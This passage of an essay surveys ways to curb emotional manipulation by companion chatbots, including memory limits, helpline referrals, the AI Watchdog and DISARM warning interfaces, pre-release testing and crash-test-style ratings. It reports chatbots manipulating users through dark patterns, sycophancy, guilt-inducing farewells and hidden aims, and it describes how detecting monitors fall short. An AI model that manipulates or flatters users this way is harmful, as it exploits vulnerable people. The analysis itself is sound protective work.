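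It is less clear how far developers should go. *Tool or Companion?* says that simulated empathy, overvalidation and humanlike presentation may gradually change how users see themselves and others, but acknowledges that some of its proposed mechanisms are still untested. A developer need not remove all of these features. A chatbot can acknowledge that Ruth's day sounds hard without inventing a former boss. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could ask questions or offer other points of view before endorsing the user's.

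If a company makes its chatbot less warm, users may leave for a warmer one. Users complained when GPT-5 seemed too formal, and OpenAI adjusted it. A sudden change can also distress people who are already attached to a chatbot, as happened with Replika in 2023.

Limits on memory are meant to reduce both profiling and attachment. An app can discard what it has learned after each session, or keep it and restrict its use. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* gives a reason besides privacy to limit memory, which is that models become more likely to agree with users when they have a lot of information about them. The case for limiting memory to reduce attachment is weaker, because access to earlier chats did not make the AI more likeable in the British trials.

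Forgetting can also harm users, and not only in a crisis. A companion that forgets a user's mother has died can accidentally hurt the user by asking how she is. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) therefore addresses the more practical question of when and how companions should use what they remember, rather than whether they should remember. One cautious rule would be to let a chatbot refer to an illness only after the user has mentioned it in the current chat, with an exception for safety.

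### Routes back to other people

To reduce isolation, a chatbot can suggest calling a friend, help write the first message or give the number of a helpline. In a crisis, these measures are meant to bring in somebody who can act. JCOTS counts weak mechanisms for disengaging users among the design features associated with emotional harm.

There is little evidence that such suggestions work. Lexa's user said that talking to other people had helped, but she is only one person. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If so, this counts against relying on referrals alone, because users have little reason to ring a helpline if the chatbot that recommends it carries on talking. Goutbeek cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which GPT-5 suggested a follow-up 99% of the time when users reported mental distress. Some of those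 offers may have been helpful, but they compete with the advice to talk to a person.

Referrals can also fail people who have nobody to call, because "talk to someone you trust" may sound like a dismissal to them. A proper test would count the calls people made and the friends they saw, since counting how often the chatbot made the suggestion would show only that the company had complied.

### Interfaces that flag manipulation

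Two experiments in 2026 tested software that warns people about manipulation while they talk to a chatbot. In *AI Watchdog*, a cartoon dog sits beside the chat and barks when a second model detects a dark pattern. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that interrupts once, after the chatbot's third reply, to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tags suspect replies. A user who opens a tag sees the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

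| | *AI Watchdog* | DISARM (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 150 Americans | 488 Americans |
| Task | Planning a trip and researching a presentation, with ten scripted manipulations in 28 replies | Seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim |
| Conditions | No help; two kinds of advance briefing; alerts that people could dismiss; alerts that required a written answer | With or without the interface |
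| Result without help | Followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions | Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the hidden aim |
| Best result with help | 53.7%, with dismissable alerts | 3.3 points |
| Source of the warnings | A model that read the conversation | The chatbot's own plan for each reply |

In one of the choices in *AI Watchdog*, the chatbot praised the lower-rated, more expensive of two hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss. Neither the briefings nor the alerts that required an answer had a statistically significant effect on overall compliance, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Writing an answer may also have taken attention away from judging the suggestion, though the researchers did not measure this.

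The dog raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissable alerts, about four of its roughly 13 barks per person followed replies with no scripted manipulation. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of those four barks were probably mistakes. The researchers do not report whether people also rejected more of the chatbot's honest suggestions, so the drop in compliance could reflect general suspicion of the chatbot.

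DISARM had a larger effect under easier conditions, because it could read the chatbot's plan and did not have to infer which tactic the chatbot was using. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, the software's labels matched those of two human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. DISARM's result is therefore closer to what near-perfect detection could achieve than to what anyone could install today.

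The warnings also reduced people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but reduced their intention to act on its advice by less. About 40% of the messages people sent with DISARM running showed no resistance. Twelve people who tried an early version found its permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming, so the final version hides most of the detail until the user asks for it.

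Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning system may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their experiment could not test this because participants had to send at least seven messages. Monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because the software has to read the whole conversation. *AI Watchdog* proposes running the software on the user's own device, since a company that monitored many conversations could learn who is easiest to manipulate.

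### Testing before release

Warnings rely on users to resist manipulation. Developers can instead test models for it before release. Several large developers publish safety frameworks that set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies.

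The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. However, Goutbeek points out that the obligations apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and that users have become intensely attached to much weaker ones. Such thresholds suit election interference better than companionship, because a companion that deprives each user of ten minutes of sleep would never reach them.

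A test for emotional harm would need long conversations, because OpenAI itself says that its safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. It would also need several languages, stored memory, and moments when pressure is likely, such as a goodbye or a cancelled subscription. Above all, it would have to include the right users. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and that a model manipulates them in one conversation out of ten. A tester who holds one conversation with each of 100 randomly chosen users would see the manipulation at least once with a probability of only

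1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^100 ≈ 18%

A tester with 100 susceptible users would almost certainly see the manipulative behavior. The tester therefore has to seek out or simulate lonely, manic and very young users, and report the results for these groups separately.

Transcripts alone cannot show whether anyone came to harm. Effects that build up over months appear mainly in data that only providers hold. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the law should give independent researchers access to this data from the start. Otherwise, companies can cite inconclusive studies while withholding the data that would settle the question, as the Centre says social media platforms have done in court.

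### Ratings modelled on car safety tests

Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would rate chatbots as Euro NCAP rates cars. Before Euro NCAP began in 1997, European law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers could hardly compare the safety of different models. Euro NCAP ran harder tests and published star ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Five-star cars later had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, although people who buy five-star cars may also drive differently.

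The chatbot version would score chatbots on crisis response, sycophancy, emotional manipulation and failures in particular languages. Goutbeek also wants a law that stops providers from obstructing the testers and requires providers to show customers the results.

The comparison with crash-test ratings for cars is weaker in two ways. A car stays the same after it is tested, but a provider can change a chatbot overnight, so testers would have to repeat their work after every substantial update. Car buyers also agree that they want protection in a crash, whereas many users prefer flattering chatbots, and someone who wants a possessive AI boyfriend might choose one because it scored badly for neediness. Ratings would probably help parents, schools and regulators more than the users most at risk.

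### What providers have announced and what they have measured

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat in November and reduce their daily chat time in steps until then. These users could still make videos and stories with characters. The same month, OpenAI described an update that trained GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment to the model. For instance, if a user says she prefers talking to ChatGPT over talking to people, the model should answer warmly but add that it is not a replacement for them.

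| Change | Published result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | None on users' wellbeing, it seems | Whether teenagers went back to friends or on to another chatbot |
| OpenAI: less encouragement of emotional reliance | 97% of replies in difficult test conversations met its standard, up from 50% | Whether users became less dependent |
| OpenAI: a penalty for sycophancy in training | Far fewer sycophantic replies in tests and early trials | Whether users made better decisions |
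| OpenAI: break reminders | None, it seems | Whether anyone takes the break |

OpenAI's figures are evidence that a company can change its model's behaviour quickly once it decides to. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and had its own software grade the replies. The figures also cover only the chatbot's replies, so even independent confirmation of them would not show how the replies affected users.

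JCOTS reports that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

### Will a company paid by engagement adopt these designs?

A company will adopt some of these measures, because possessive farewells and unwelcome replies can drive customers away. It has less reason to give up curiosity teasers, which work well and which users hardly resent. Effective disclosure also costs money, so few companies will volunteer it. After reading the chatbot's instructions, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

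Customers sometimes demand that companies restore a risky design. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o within days of the protests in August 2025, and Replika brought back erotic role-play for some users. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective.

Goutbeek would first ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To carry advertisements, a provider would have to show that its product neither responds to emotional or therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. A narrower fallback is to ban paid influence inside a chatbot's answers. This would be easier to pass, since Goutbeek found in April 2026 that no major provider sold such influence. The bookshop experiment suggests that this narrower ban would also remove the most powerful form of chatbot advertising.

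An advertising ban might deprive people who cannot pay of AI support. Goutbeek answers that if this support has medical benefits, health services should test and provide it, and if it has none, nobody loses much. But a housebound man may value a chatbot's company even if it has no medical benefit. Provision by health services does offer a better source of income than advertising, though, because a health service that pays for a chatbot wants its patients to recover and has no stake in how long they chat.

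Subscriptions are only a partial remedy, since attachment also keeps people paying. Goutbeek therefore proposes a duty of care based on how people use a product, not how the company markets it. This duty would ban guilt-inducing farewells. He would also require providers to let users take their data elsewhere. Ruth could then move Tom's memories to a competitor that doesn't pressure her to keep talking when she wants to go to bed, although she would probably still be attached to him.
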